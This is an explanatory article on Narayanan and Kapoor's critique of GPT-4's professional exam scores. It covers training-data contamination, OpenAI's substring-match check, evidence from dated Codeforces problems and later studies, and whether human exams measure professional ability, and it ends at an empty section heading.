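# Narayanan and Kapoor on GPT-4's exam results and benchmark contamination

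## OpenAI's exam results for GPT-4 and its case for them

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released it in March 2023 and reported its scores on exams written for people, including a simulated bar exam on which it placed at about the 90th percentile of human candidates. That month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with the essay *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They argued that OpenAI may have tested the model on material from its training data, and that such exams are in any case a poor way to compare a model with a professional.

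Narayanan is a professor at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor is a doctoral candidate at the same center and will become an assistant professor at UC Berkeley in fall 2027. They have since renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, and much of their later work is about how to evaluate AI systems.

### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Some are written for machines, while others, including the ones in this dispute, are exams that people take to enter a university or a profession.

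A model's training data is the text it learns from. GPT-4's included public material, such as web pages, and licensed material. OpenAI has not described the data in more detail, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains a given exam question. The first GPT-4 had a training cutoff of September 2021, meaning that its training data included only a small amount of text from after that date.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce material from that data, in whole or in part. Contamination inflates an exam score only if the model retains something that helps it answer, and a model may retain nothing useful from a question that appeared once among billions of sentences.

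### The scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for more than thirty exams and exam sections. The one that got the most attention was the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in many US states, which consists of multiple-choice questions, essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. On its launch page, OpenAI placed GPT-4 in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%, a ranking that later researchers disputed.

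There is much less room to dispute that GPT-4 passed the bar exam. Outside collaborators at the legal technology company Casetext and at Stanford's CodeX center ran the exam for OpenAI. Their paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, gives the total as 297, one point below OpenAI's figure, and puts the states' pass marks between 260 and 273.

The other results were uneven. The table shows a selection, with the percentile among human test takers in parentheses where OpenAI gave one. AP exams are college-level exams for American high-school students, marked from 1 to 5.

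| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 (~90th) | 213 / 400 (~10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (~88th) | 149 (~40th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 169 / 170 (~99th) | 154 / 170 (~63rd) |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal, 2020 | 87 / 150 (99th–100th) | 43 / 150 (31st–33rd) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0th–7th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
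| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 / 150 (6th–12th) | 36 / 150 (10th–19th) |
| LeetCode, easy | 31 / 41 | 12 / 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | 21 / 80 | 8 / 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | 3 / 45 | 0 / 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

The last four rows are programming tests. LeetCode is a website of practice problems, many like those employers set in job interviews. GPT-4 solved three quarters of the easy problems, about a quarter of the medium ones and 7% of the hard ones.

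Codeforces hosts programming contests, each with a known date, and rates the difficulty of problems and the skill of human contestants. It uses the Elo system, as chess does, so a contestant's rating rises or falls depending on whether they do better or worse than expected from their current rating. To rate GPT-4, OpenAI allowed it 10 attempts at each problem in 10 recent contests. For each contest, OpenAI repeatedly adjusted the rating, as if the model kept repeating the same performance, until the rating stopped changing. The published figure is an average over many simulated runs of the 10 contests.

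In about half of those runs GPT-4 solved nothing, which counts as a rating of zero and pulls the average down to 392. Its best single contest rating was about 1300. The average therefore describes a model that often failed completely and sometimes did respectably, unlike a contestant who consistently performs at 392. Codeforces users took the number at face value. On launch day hxu10 (2023) wrote on the site that even a newbie could beat GPT-4, and noted with some pride that no other exam on OpenAI's list had put the model below the 5th percentile.

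### Why OpenAI thought the scores were sound

OpenAI did no training aimed at these exams. It attributed the results to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, rather than to post-training, the shorter stage in which human feedback shapes its answers. To test this, it gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice sections before and after post-training. The model averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after.

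OpenAI also tried to choose exams that were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. It used either the most recent official exams it could find publicly or practice exams from 2022–2023 editions of study books it had bought. Text published after September 2021 should mostly be absent from the training data, and text from a book for sale is less likely to be freely available on the web.

This protection varied from exam to exam. The Biology Olympiad paper dates from 2020, well before the cutoff, and a new edition of a study book can reprint old questions. The bar exam looks better protected. The ABA Journal reported, under the headline *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, that GPT-4 took the July 2022 exam, ten months after the cutoff. Even the AI Snake Oil essay makes an exception for the bar exam, in a footnote that says the collaborators had probably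 prepared it fresh.

OpenAI also tried to avoid tuning its method to the test. For most multiple-choice sections, it used two exams, developing its prompts and procedure on one and then running the other once for the final score. It also ran the free-response questions only once. To mark essays that called for good writing, it hired people with experience grading that kind of essay.

OpenAI acknowledged that "a minority of the problems" in the exams had appeared in GPT-4's training data. To account for this, it scored each exam twice, once in full and once without the questions it had found in the training data, and reported the lower score. On SAT Math, GPT-4 scored 710 on the full exam and 700 on the reduced one, so OpenAI published 700. Removing the questions raised the LSAT score from 163 to 169, and OpenAI published 163.

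The check marked all of GRE Writing as seen, along with 79% of AP English Language and 92% of AP English Literature, which left too little of these three exams to produce a second score. GPT-4's results on them were mediocre or poor, so the missing comparison does not affect any of the scores that made news. After taking these steps, OpenAI wrote, "We believe the results to be representative."

### The substring match

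All of this depends on how OpenAI decided which questions the model had seen. OpenAI used a substring match, a search for exact pieces of a test question in the training data. It worked as follows:

1. Strip the spaces and symbols from both the exam question and the training data, leaving only letters and digits.
2. Pick three pieces of the question at random, each 50 characters long. If the whole question is shorter than that, use all of it.
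3. Search the training data for each piece.
4. If any one of the three turns up, flag the question as contaminated.
5. Remove the flagged questions and compute the score again.

The search can usually still find a question after a small local change. A question of 500 characters contains 451 possible pieces, and altering a single character changes at most 50 of them, so the chance that all three randomly chosen pieces include the altered character is roughly one in 700. The search may miss a copy with changes scattered throughout, since every piece may differ from the original.

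OpenAI itself listed the check's main weaknesses. The check can miss a slightly different copy of a question (a false negative) or flag a question the model never saw (a false positive). False positives can arise because the search covered only the question and its accompanying text, not the answer. A reading passage from a published book can therefore trigger the flag even if the exam question about it is not in the training data.

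This probably happened with AP English Literature. OpenAI used the exam's three essay questions from 2022, which came out after the training cutoff, yet the check flagged all of them. The most likely explanation is that the check found the literary passages, or the standard wording of the instructions, in older text.

OpenAI also did not check the post-training data, reasoning that it is vastly smaller than the pre-training data and unlikely to contain any particular question. The before-and-after comparison gives some independent support for this decision. GPT-4 did almost as well on the multiple-choice questions before post-training, so leaked questions in the post-training data cannot have added much to the average.

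### Did flagged questions get better answers?

GPT-4 did worse on the LSAT multiple-choice questions that the contamination check flagged as seen in training than on the rest. It got 25 of the 39 flagged questions right (64.1%) and 51 of the 61 unflagged ones (83.6%). If its scores came from memorization, it should have done better on the flagged questions.

The gap is 19.5 percentage points in favor of the questions it had supposedly not seen. (The technical report has a "degradation" column that gives 10.01% for the LSAT. Its caption describes the column as the difference between the unflagged and flagged scores, but the figures are in fact the relative change from the full score to the unflagged one.)

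The next table makes the same comparison using the raw percentages for the LSAT and four other sets of multiple-choice questions. A positive gap means GPT-4 did better on unflagged questions.

| Multiple-choice questions | Flagged: correct | Unflagged: correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 51 of 61 (83.6%) | +19.5 |
| GRE Quantitative | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 23 of 26 (88.5%) | +17.0 |
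| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 146 of 200 (73.0%) | 661 of 880 (75.1%) | +2.1 |
| AP English Language | 14 of 24 (58.3%) | 10 of 21 (47.6%) | −10.7 |
| AP English Literature | 34 of 45 (75.6%) | 6 of 10 (60.0%) | −15.6 |

GPT-4 did better on the flagged AP English Literature questions than on the unflagged ones, as memorization would predict, but only ten questions were unflagged. Two more correct answers among those ten would have reversed the gap. The medical questions, which come from a study program for doctors, are by far the largest set, and GPT-4 scored almost the same on the flagged and unflagged ones.

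None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, because the flagged and unflagged questions differ and one group may be harder. A difference in difficulty is a more natural explanation of the LSAT result than GPT-4 doing worse on questions because it had seen them. The comparisons also depend on the check sorting the questions correctly. If the check missed reworded copies, the unflagged group also contains questions GPT-4 had seen, and similar scores in the two groups would be weak evidence that memorization did not matter.

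OpenAI based its case on the pattern across all the exams. It reported that leaving out the flagged questions raised the score in 15 exam sections and lowered it in 17, mostly by small amounts. If memorization had been driving the results, the scores should have fallen much more consistently. OpenAI concluded that contamination was "not a substantive confounder on the overall results", meaning that it did not account for GPT-4's performance.

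## The two objections in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay

Narayanan and Kapoor raised two objections to GPT-4's exam results, which roughly match the two halves of the phrase "the wrong answer to the wrong question" in their essay's title. They first argued that the results may be wrong because of contamination, meaning that GPT-4 had already seen some of the test material. Their second objection, which they considered the bigger problem, was that an exam written for people reveals little about how a language model would handle a professional's work.

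### Old and new Codeforces problems

Codeforces was useful to Narayanan and Kapoor because its problems have dates. The engineer Horace He had tested GPT-4 on easy Codeforces problems, ten from before 2021 and ten recent ones. It solved all ten older problems and none of the recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, ten successes would all be among the older problems about once in 185,000 tries.

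That rules out luck, but the older and newer problems could differ in other ways. For example, easy problems may have become harder over the years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ran a narrower test, described in their AI Snake Oil essay, using problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before September 5, but it solved none from after September 12. Problems are unlikely to get much harder in a week, and the drop occurs in the same month as GPT-4's training cutoff.

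The essay does not give the number of problems or attempts in this test, so it is hard to know what "regularly" means. Despite the zero, GPT-4 could occasionally solve a Codeforces problem it had not seen. It solved at least one problem in about half of the simulated runs behind OpenAI's Codeforces rating.

As a more direct probe, Narayanan and Kapoor also gave GPT-4 the title of a Codeforces problem. Its answer included a link to the exact contest in which the problem had appeared, and a contest round number that was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have retained the link from training. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this definitive proof that it had memorized problems. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the probe worked "in some cases".

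The probe shows that the training data included pages about these problems and that GPT-4 retained something from them, but not that it retained the solutions. A model could associate a title with a web address and still be unable to write the program. The evidence about whether GPT-4 retained the solutions comes from the sudden drop in September 2021.

### From Codeforces to the other exams

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence of memorization comes from Codeforces, but OpenAI's published rating there was sound. They did not claim that memorization had inflated it, and they pointed out that OpenAI had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very badly. They also largely exempted GPT-4's most famous score, its bar exam result, accepting that the exam was probably new. OpenAI's check found none of the exam's questions in the training data.

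Their case against the remaining exams is indirect. It runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4 solved easy Codeforces problems from before its training cutoff and failed on easy problems from just after it.
2. The likely reason is that it had memorized solutions, or enough of them to fill in the rest.
3. OpenAI took most of its other exams from publicly available material, so the training data may contain their questions or close copies.
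4. OpenAI's contamination check could not reliably find close copies.
5. Memorization may therefore have inflated some of the other scores too.

The argument is weakest when it extends from programming to the other exams. A programming problem may appear online many times along with its solutions, while a question from a recent study book may appear once or not at all. Memorization also helps most on questions a model could not otherwise answer. GPT-4 rarely solved an unseen Codeforces problem, so a memorized solution could turn a near-certain failure into a success. Having seen the exact question would help much less on a biology question that it could answer from general knowledge.

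Narayanan and Kapoor could not test this, because they knew of no clean way to sort the other exams' questions by date. They thought it "unlikely that OpenAI was able to avoid contamination", but added that no one could be certain given OpenAI's lack of transparency. They were similarly cautious about the legal and medical tests in slides for a talk that October, writing that "we can't be sure" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). They also asked there whether GPT-4 passed the bar exam or simply memorized the answers, but did not repeat the footnote's point that the exam was probably fresh.

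In the footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest avoiding the problem by writing a new exam each time or keeping the test questions entirely private, though privacy takes some effort. The researchers behind HELM, a Stanford project that scores language models on many measures at once, had asked OpenAI to leave their test questions out of its training data. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that anyone who hosted a copy of the questions elsewhere could accidentally undo this.

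### Why they called the substring match brittle

OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching its training data for exact 50-character pieces of each question. Narayanan and Kapoor call this method brittle because it would not detect a copy of a question with the names and numbers changed. That is a little too strong, because the search could still find such a copy if the piece it used contained no names or numbers. Fifty characters without spaces is about ten words, and a long question may well contain ten words in a row with no name or number. But the objection holds for a short mathematics problem with a number in every line, or for any thoroughly paraphrased question.

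Narayanan and Kapoor suggested using embedding distances instead. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase should be close to the original. Someone still has to choose the distance within which two texts count as a match. A small distance would miss some paraphrases, while a large one might flag every question about the same point of contract law. They acknowledged that this choice has no objective answer.

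An invented example shows why missed copies matter. Suppose an exam has 100 equally difficult questions and the model saw 40 of them in training. It answers 90% of those correctly and 60% of the rest. The contamination check detects only half of the 40 seen questions.

| Questions | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen and flagged | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Seen but missed | 20 | 18 | 90% |
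| Unseen | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Full exam | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| "Clean" exam, without the flagged questions | 80 | 54 | 67.5% |

Contamination raised the model's score by 12 percentage points, from 60%, its accuracy on unseen questions, to 72% on the full exam. The "clean" score is 67.5%, so the effect appears to be only 4.5 points. A worse check would make it appear even smaller. If the check caught only 5 of the 40 seen questions, removing them would lower the score by less than one point.

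This weakens OpenAI's main reassurance that removing the flagged questions barely changed most scores. A small change could mean that memorization hardly mattered, or that the check missed most of the exam material in GPT-4's training data.

Missed copies cannot explain the LSAT result, however, because GPT-4 did about 20 points worse on the flagged questions than on the rest. In the example, the model gets 90% of the flagged questions right and 67.5% of the others. Missing more copies would narrow that gap, since the unflagged group would contain a larger share of seen questions, but it would not reverse it. False alarms would also only narrow the gap, as long as the check did better than chance. The LSAT result therefore still suggests a difference in difficulty, even if the check was as bad as Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

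### Changing the wording of a question

Without dates to work with, Narayanan and Kapoor looked for other signs of memorization. One is sensitivity to wording, since a model that has memorized the answer to a question may fail when the same problem is set in a different story.

Their example came from a business school exam. In *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA*, Terwiesch (2023) gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, the final exam of an operations management course at the University of Pennsylvania and graded its work B to B−. One question was about the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process's output, at an imaginary iron ore factory in Latin America. Terwiesch gave the answer an A+ and praised ChatGPT's explanation, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *ChatGPT Passed an MBA Exam. What's Next?*.

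Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies analogy and abstraction in AI, rewrote a question on which ChatGPT had earned an A+, changing the scenario but keeping the underlying problem. ChatGPT did badly on the new version, as Mitchell recounts in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 088*. She concluded that one good answer does not show that a model understands the concept behind the question.

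This was a single question put to an older model, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a more elaborate experiment would be valuable. A reader soon commented under the essay that GPT-4 had answered Mitchell's prompt correctly every time in a brief trial. GPT-4 probably had not memorized the reworded question, because Mitchell published it in February 2023 and OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, although it continued to adjust the model after that. The reader's trial was informal, but it used the model in dispute. In March 2023, Mitchell thought that outsiders could not test GPT-4 properly because they had neither the version that took the exams nor the exact test material.

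Sensitivity to wording is also ambiguous evidence of memorization. A model might fail on a reworded question because it had memorized the original, or because its reasoning is unreliable and happened to work the first time. By October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor were listing prompt sensitivity and contamination as separate problems in evaluating language models.

### Exams for people and construct validity

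The second objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people assume it measures. This objection would hold even if GPT-4's training data had contained no exam questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor treated memorization as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces the answer to a question that appeared word for word in its training data. Further along, it adapts a solution learned from many questions of the same type. They argued that the training data is so large that it inevitably includes something close to almost any exam question, so a model can succeed with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. A high score is then poor evidence of the deeper reasoning that human candidates develop and later use at work.

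This also broadens what counts as contamination. Bar exam questions come from a narrow range, and in a sense any two of them resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that having *any* bar exam questions in the training data might therefore make a model look more useful than it is. Using a new exam does not prevent this, so the argument applies to GPT-4's bar exam score even though their first objection mostly does not.

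They credited the point about construct validity to the linguist Emily Bender, who had argued that tests designed for humans lack it when applied to bots. An exam for people can be short because it relies on other things that are true of the people taking it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis gave VentureBeat an example from biology. Every student knows that an animal is born, lives for a while and dies, so exams don't test it, but anyone running a laboratory or a barnyard needs to understand it. An examiner can take this knowledge for granted when a student passes, but it is not clear that the same holds for a language model.

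Another weakness of professional exams is that they test subject knowledge more than practical skill, which is harder to measure in a standardized test. Critics had complained about this emphasis long before language models took the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it made comparing the models with people especially misleading, because the exams gave extra weight to "precisely the thing that language models are good at."

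They expected the difference to show when the world changes. A lawyer may have to work out the consequences of a new technology or a court decision from last week, and a model would have few similar cases in its training data. They offered this as an illustration and did not test it. Their argument shows that an exam score does not settle whether GPT-4 was capable of deeper reasoning, but it does not show that GPT-4 lacked it. Mitchell told VentureBeat that it was unknown whether models of this kind could ever reason as people do.

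The essay's subtitle is stronger than its argument. In the subtitle, Narayanan and Kapoor call human benchmarks "meaningless for bots", but in the body they write that the results tell us "very little" about how a bot would handle a professional's real problems. The wording in the October slides was "almost nothing". They also accept in the essay that shallow reasoning may be enough for some real tasks, in which case an exam score could help somewhat to predict performance on them.

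### What they wanted instead

Narayanan and Kapoor first considered comparing the model with professionals who can look things up. This would be somewhat better, because professionals have internet access at work but not in an exam. They rejected this comparison too, because it still treats the model as a rival to the professional. They called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched", and pointed out that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. This statistic is weaker than it sounds, because an occupation that lost nine tenths of its workers would not count as eliminated.

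Narayanan and Kapoor proposed testing models on tasks that professionals actually do. In academia, for instance, a model could summarize a paper full of another field's jargon in plainer language. They warned that contamination can affect these tests too. Some people were already trying out language models as peer reviewers, for example, and a model may have seen the paper it is reviewing.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would be even better to study professionals who use AI in their work. They called two early studies promising, one of programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, and one of people using ChatGPT for writing. They later added an update about a Microsoft and OpenAI paper on GPT-4 and the US medical licensing exam. They welcomed its use of paywalled questions, which GPT-4 was less likely to have memorized, but noted that the paper did not evaluate the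 model in real clinical work.

They also thought qualitative research should come first, because the tools were too new for anyone to know what to count. Scott Guthrie of Microsoft had reported that 40% of the code checked in by Copilot users was AI-generated and unmodified. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that much business software consists of templates and routine logic that programmers would otherwise copy and paste. Copilot would save programmers almost no time if that was the part it wrote.

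## Did GPT-4 recall answers it had seen?

Horace He's comparison of ten older and ten recent Codeforces problems gives only a rough idea of the size of the gap. A model that could solve a quarter of recent easy problems would fail all ten about once in 18 tries. Two groups of researchers have since made the same comparison with thousands of problems.

### Thousands of dated problems

In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,957 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and sorted them into three levels using the site's difficulty ratings. They gave each problem to GPT-4 and submitted its program to Codeforces, which accepts a program only if it passes every test.

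The table shows what share of problems GPT-4 solved among those from before its training cutoff and those from after it. In the last two columns, GPT-4 had five attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one program was accepted.

| Difficulty | Before cutoff, one attempt | After cutoff, one attempt | Before cutoff, five attempts | After cutoff, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
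| Easy | 81.4% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 20.1% |
| Medium | 43.7% | 0% | 69.0% | 3.1% |
| Hard | 11.4% | 0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |

Given one attempt at each problem, GPT-4 did about as well on old hard problems as on new easy ones. Horace He's result, in which GPT-4 solved none of ten new easy problems, fits these figures, since a model that solves 11.7% of such problems will fail ten in a row 29% of the time. But his result made GPT-4 look slightly worse than it was.

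In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues compared 6,693 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff with 1,378 from after it. The share of tests that GPT-4's programs passed fell from 37% to 16%. This measure is more lenient, because a faulty program often passes some of the tests.

Roberts and colleagues also looked for a more specific sign of memorization. Programmers post many Codeforces solutions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and a model is more likely to remember something that appears many times in its training data. The researchers therefore counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub projects and tested whether this count predicted GPT-4's success, after allowing for the problem's difficulty.

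It did, but only for problems from before the cutoff. For those problems, each time the count grew by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of passing a test (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) rose by 4.4%, an odds ratio of 1.044. After the cutoff, the odds ratio was 1.000, so the count made no difference.

The effect before the cutoff is small. If GPT-4 passes 37% of the tests on a typical older problem, it would pass about 44% on one with a thousand times as many mentions. The result is useful because the effect disappears after the cutoff. If popular problems were easier in some way that the difficulty ratings missed, GPT-4 should also have done better on the popular new ones.

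The pattern was less clear for GPT-3.5 and Google's Code Bison, whose ranges of uncertainty before and after the cutoff overlapped. The GitHub count also did not predict whether GPT-4 could give a problem's title from its number, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from Narayanan and Kapoor's probe with problem titles.

Roberts and colleagues ran a second comparison on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles. The answer to each puzzle is usually a single number, and people are expected to write a program to find it. GPT-4 had to give the number directly, and it solved none of the more than 70 puzzles published after the cutoff. On the older puzzles, the GitHub count predicted GPT-4's success much more strongly than it did on Codeforces, with an odds ratio of 1.476.

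Project Euler is a good test of recall because lists of its answers are on GitHub, and many of the answers are very hard to produce without either running a program or remembering them. That difficulty also makes it a poor test of ability, so GPT-4's failures after the cutoff do not show that it could not have written a working program.

Recall does not explain all of GPT-4's results on Codeforces. On problems published after its training cutoff, GPT-4 still solved some of the easy ones and did worse on harder ones, as human programmers do. A model that could only repeat old solutions would have done equally badly on new problems at every level of difficulty.

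### Could the problems have changed instead?

There are signs that Codeforces problems changed over the years. Huang and colleagues recorded how each of GPT-4's rejected programs failed. The share that failed on the first test, usually the example given in the problem, was 49% for problems from 2010, 77% for 2020 and 91% for 2022. Most of that rise came before the training cutoff, so the style of the problems had probably been changing for years.

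Roberts and colleagues checked whether the mix of topics and difficulty levels had shifted, and found no significant difference. But their test statistic for difficulty was 0.073, far below the value of about 3 that chance alone would typically give. They appear to have used proportions where the test requires counts, which would leave it almost unable to detect a shift. The main results do not depend on this check, because Huang and colleagues compared problems within the same difficulty level and the GitHub analysis allowed for difficulty.

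Another model provides a better check. DeepSeek-Coder is a programming model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it probably had training data from well after September 2021. If new problems had become much harder, it should have struggled with them too. Huang and colleagues compared the two models on easy problems:

| Model | January 2020 to September 2021 | September 2021 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
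| GPT-4 | 73.2% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 22.7% | 12.5% |

DeepSeek-Coder's score fell by almost half, so harder problems may explain part of GPT-4's decline, but they cannot explain most of it. If GPT-4's score had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about 40%, but it dropped to 11.5%.

The best evidence that the problems didn't change comes from GPT-4 Turbo, a later version with a training cutoff of April 2023. It did slightly worse than GPT-4 on easy problems from before September 2021, GPT-4's cutoff, but better on those from between the two cutoffs. Both models did badly on problems from after April 2023. The drop moved with the cutoff, as one would expect if it came from the training data. A change on the Codeforces website would have affected both models at the same time.

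Huang and colleagues also produced a similar pattern on purpose. They gave DeepSeek-Coder and another open model, CodeLlama, extra training on 7,000 contest problems from before 2017, with about ten solutions to each. Both models improved considerably on problems from that period, but not on recent ones.

GPT-4 may also have had the necessary ability but needed a better prompt. Asking it to explain its method before writing the program raised its score on new easy problems from 11.5% to 16.2%. Adding solved examples of similar problems brought it to 16.5%, and simplifying the problem statement did not help. Asking for an explanation and simplifying the statement each left its score on new hard problems at zero.

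Together, these results make it very likely that exposure to the problems during training caused most of the drop. They do not show whether GPT-4 memorized whole programs or only the key ideas behind solutions, since either would produce a drop at the cutoff.

### Why LeetCode gave a different picture

GPT-4 looked much better on LeetCode. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Microsoft researchers tested it on 100 problems posted after October 8, 2022, more than a year after its training cutoff. GPT-4 did about as well as the site's human users. If it could solve only problems it had seen, it should have failed on these too.

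One possible explanation is that some LeetCode problems are older than their posting dates. Codeforces needs original problems because contestants could otherwise look up the solutions, but a practice site like LeetCode has less need for them. Some of LeetCode's problems may start as interview questions that users report to the site, and close copies could have been online for years by then. In that case, GPT-4 would have trained on versions of some of the 100 problems before LeetCode posted them.

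The other explanation is that Codeforces problems are harder. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from problems with known release dates on LeetCode, Codeforces and a third contest site, AtCoder. They found the Codeforces problems considerably harder than the rest, even though these came only from the site's easier contests. A model with moderate programming ability could therefore do fairly well on new LeetCode problems but fail almost all new Codeforces problems.

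GPT-4's LeetCode score was partly recall if the problems were old, but reflected real ability if they were just easier. The Microsoft test cannot distinguish between these two explanations, and both may be partly true. But the test counts against the strongest reading of the Codeforces results, that GPT-4 could not program without a memorized solution.

### Exams without dated questions

Most of the exams on OpenAI's list do not allow a comparison by date, so researchers have looked for memorization in other ways. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on two sets of official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Narayanan and Kapoor welcomed this Microsoft and OpenAI paper for its use of paywalled questions, but only the larger set was paywalled. The researchers bought the 2,173 self-assessment questions in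 that set. The other 376 questions came from files that anyone can download from the exam's website.

GPT-4 answered 86.65% of the paywalled questions correctly and 86.70% of the free ones, both well above the pass mark of roughly 60%. If it had memorized many of the free questions, it should have done better on them than on the paywalled ones. Chance could hide a difference of three or four percentage points in sets of this size, but probably not a much larger one.

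The comparison works only if GPT-4 was trained on the free questions and not on the paywalled ones, and neither is certain. Paywalled questions can leak onto the open web. The free questions may have been new to GPT-4, since their file addresses contain the date October 2021, a month after the training cutoff, though the questions themselves could be older than the files.

Nori and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 recite the questions. They gave it the first half of a question and compared its continuation with the real second half. On SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading-comprehension questions, its continuation was almost identical to the original 17% of the time. On the medical questions, its continuation never reached a 50% match.

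They point out that a close match on this probe is good evidence that a question was in the training data, but the lack of one does not show that it was absent. The probe also tests whether a model can reproduce a question's wording, and a model might have memorized the answer without being able to do that.

About one question in seven referred to an image, which this version of GPT-4 could not process. It still answered 70% of these correctly in the paywalled set and 80% in the free set. The text often contains enough information to answer without the image, so GPT-4 could have answered these questions without recalling them. In one example, a man has had heartburn for ten years after late or spicy meals, and the correct answer is the most common cause of such symptoms, so the photograph isn't needed. GPT-3.5 had almost the same gap between the two sets, with 44% and 53%, so the free questions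 were probably easier to answer without the image.

Another way to deal with contamination is to use an exam written after the model was trained. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) gave ChatGPT an algorithms and data structures exam that about 200 computer science students at the University of Tübingen took on February 16, 2023. They copied GPT-3.5's answers out by hand and mixed them in with the students' papers. The graders, who did not know about the experiment, gave the model 20.5 points out of 40, just above the pass mark of 20.

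After GPT-4 came out, Bordt and von Luxburg gave it the exam too. It scored 24 points, about the same as the student average of 23.9, although this time the grading was not blind. GPT-4 got no points on two of the ten exercises.

GPT-4 cannot have memorized this exam, but it had probably seen plenty of similar material. Bordt and von Luxburg warn that the topics are standard and solved exercises on them are easy to find online. They conclude that passing the exam does not show that ChatGPT understands computer science the way one would expect of a student who passed.

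GPT-4 matched the average student on the Tübingen exam but failed nearly all the later Codeforces problems, even though both were new and both were about algorithms. This is probably because a course exam mostly tests methods that students have been taught, while a contest problem requires something less familiar.

This limits how far Narayanan and Kapoor's Codeforces finding extends to the other exams. Memorization greatly inflated GPT-4's results on old contest problems, but the medical and Tübingen results do not suggest that GPT-4 had to have seen the questions to do well on exams about standard material. Those results cover only two subjects and do not rule out a smaller effect from memorization.

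### Newer models

Some later models also did worse on newer problems, but not on every website. Jain and colleagues compared models' results by the month in which problems were published, starting with May 2023. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, did worse on LeetCode problems published after its cutoff in late 2023. On AtCoder, both companies' models did about as well on newer problems as on older ones.

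Several other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 family, showed no sharp drop on either site. This makes it unlikely that LeetCode's problems suddenly became harder, since that should have affected the other models too. Claude 3's results hardly changed even though its training cutoff, August 2023, fell in the middle of the period, so a cutoff does not always produce a visible drop. How much a model gains from old problems presumably depends on how many solutions its training data contained and how well it could solve the problems without having seen those solutions.

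Changing the programming language can also make memorized solutions less useful. In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models 721 LeetCode problems from 2021 to 2025 and asked for solutions in Java, which is very widely used, and in three less common languages. LeetCode does not support two of these, Haskell and OCaml, so there are probably far fewer solutions in them for a model to memorize.

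| Model | Java | Scala | OCaml | Haskell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.2% | 19.3% | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 58.4% | 52.2% | 42.3% |

GPT-5 solved more of the problems in OCaml than GPT-4o did in Java. Its success rate was 19 percentage points lower in Haskell than in Java, but its Haskell programs also failed to compile more often, by about the same margin. A program that fails to compile breaks the rules of the language and cannot run. GPT-5 therefore seems to have struggled in Haskell mainly with writing valid code, and less often with finding a method that worked.

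These results make it unlikely that GPT-5 was mostly copying finished programs, but they do not rule out recall. A model could still reuse the method from a Java solution it had seen and rewrite it in OCaml. The scores understate what GPT-5 could do, because Lang and colleagues turned off its step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison with the older models fairer.

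## Do human exam scores say how a model will do at work?

Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection, about construct validity, concerns what people can conclude from an exam score. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* makes the general point that a test score matters only for the inferences people can draw from it.

### From a score to a job

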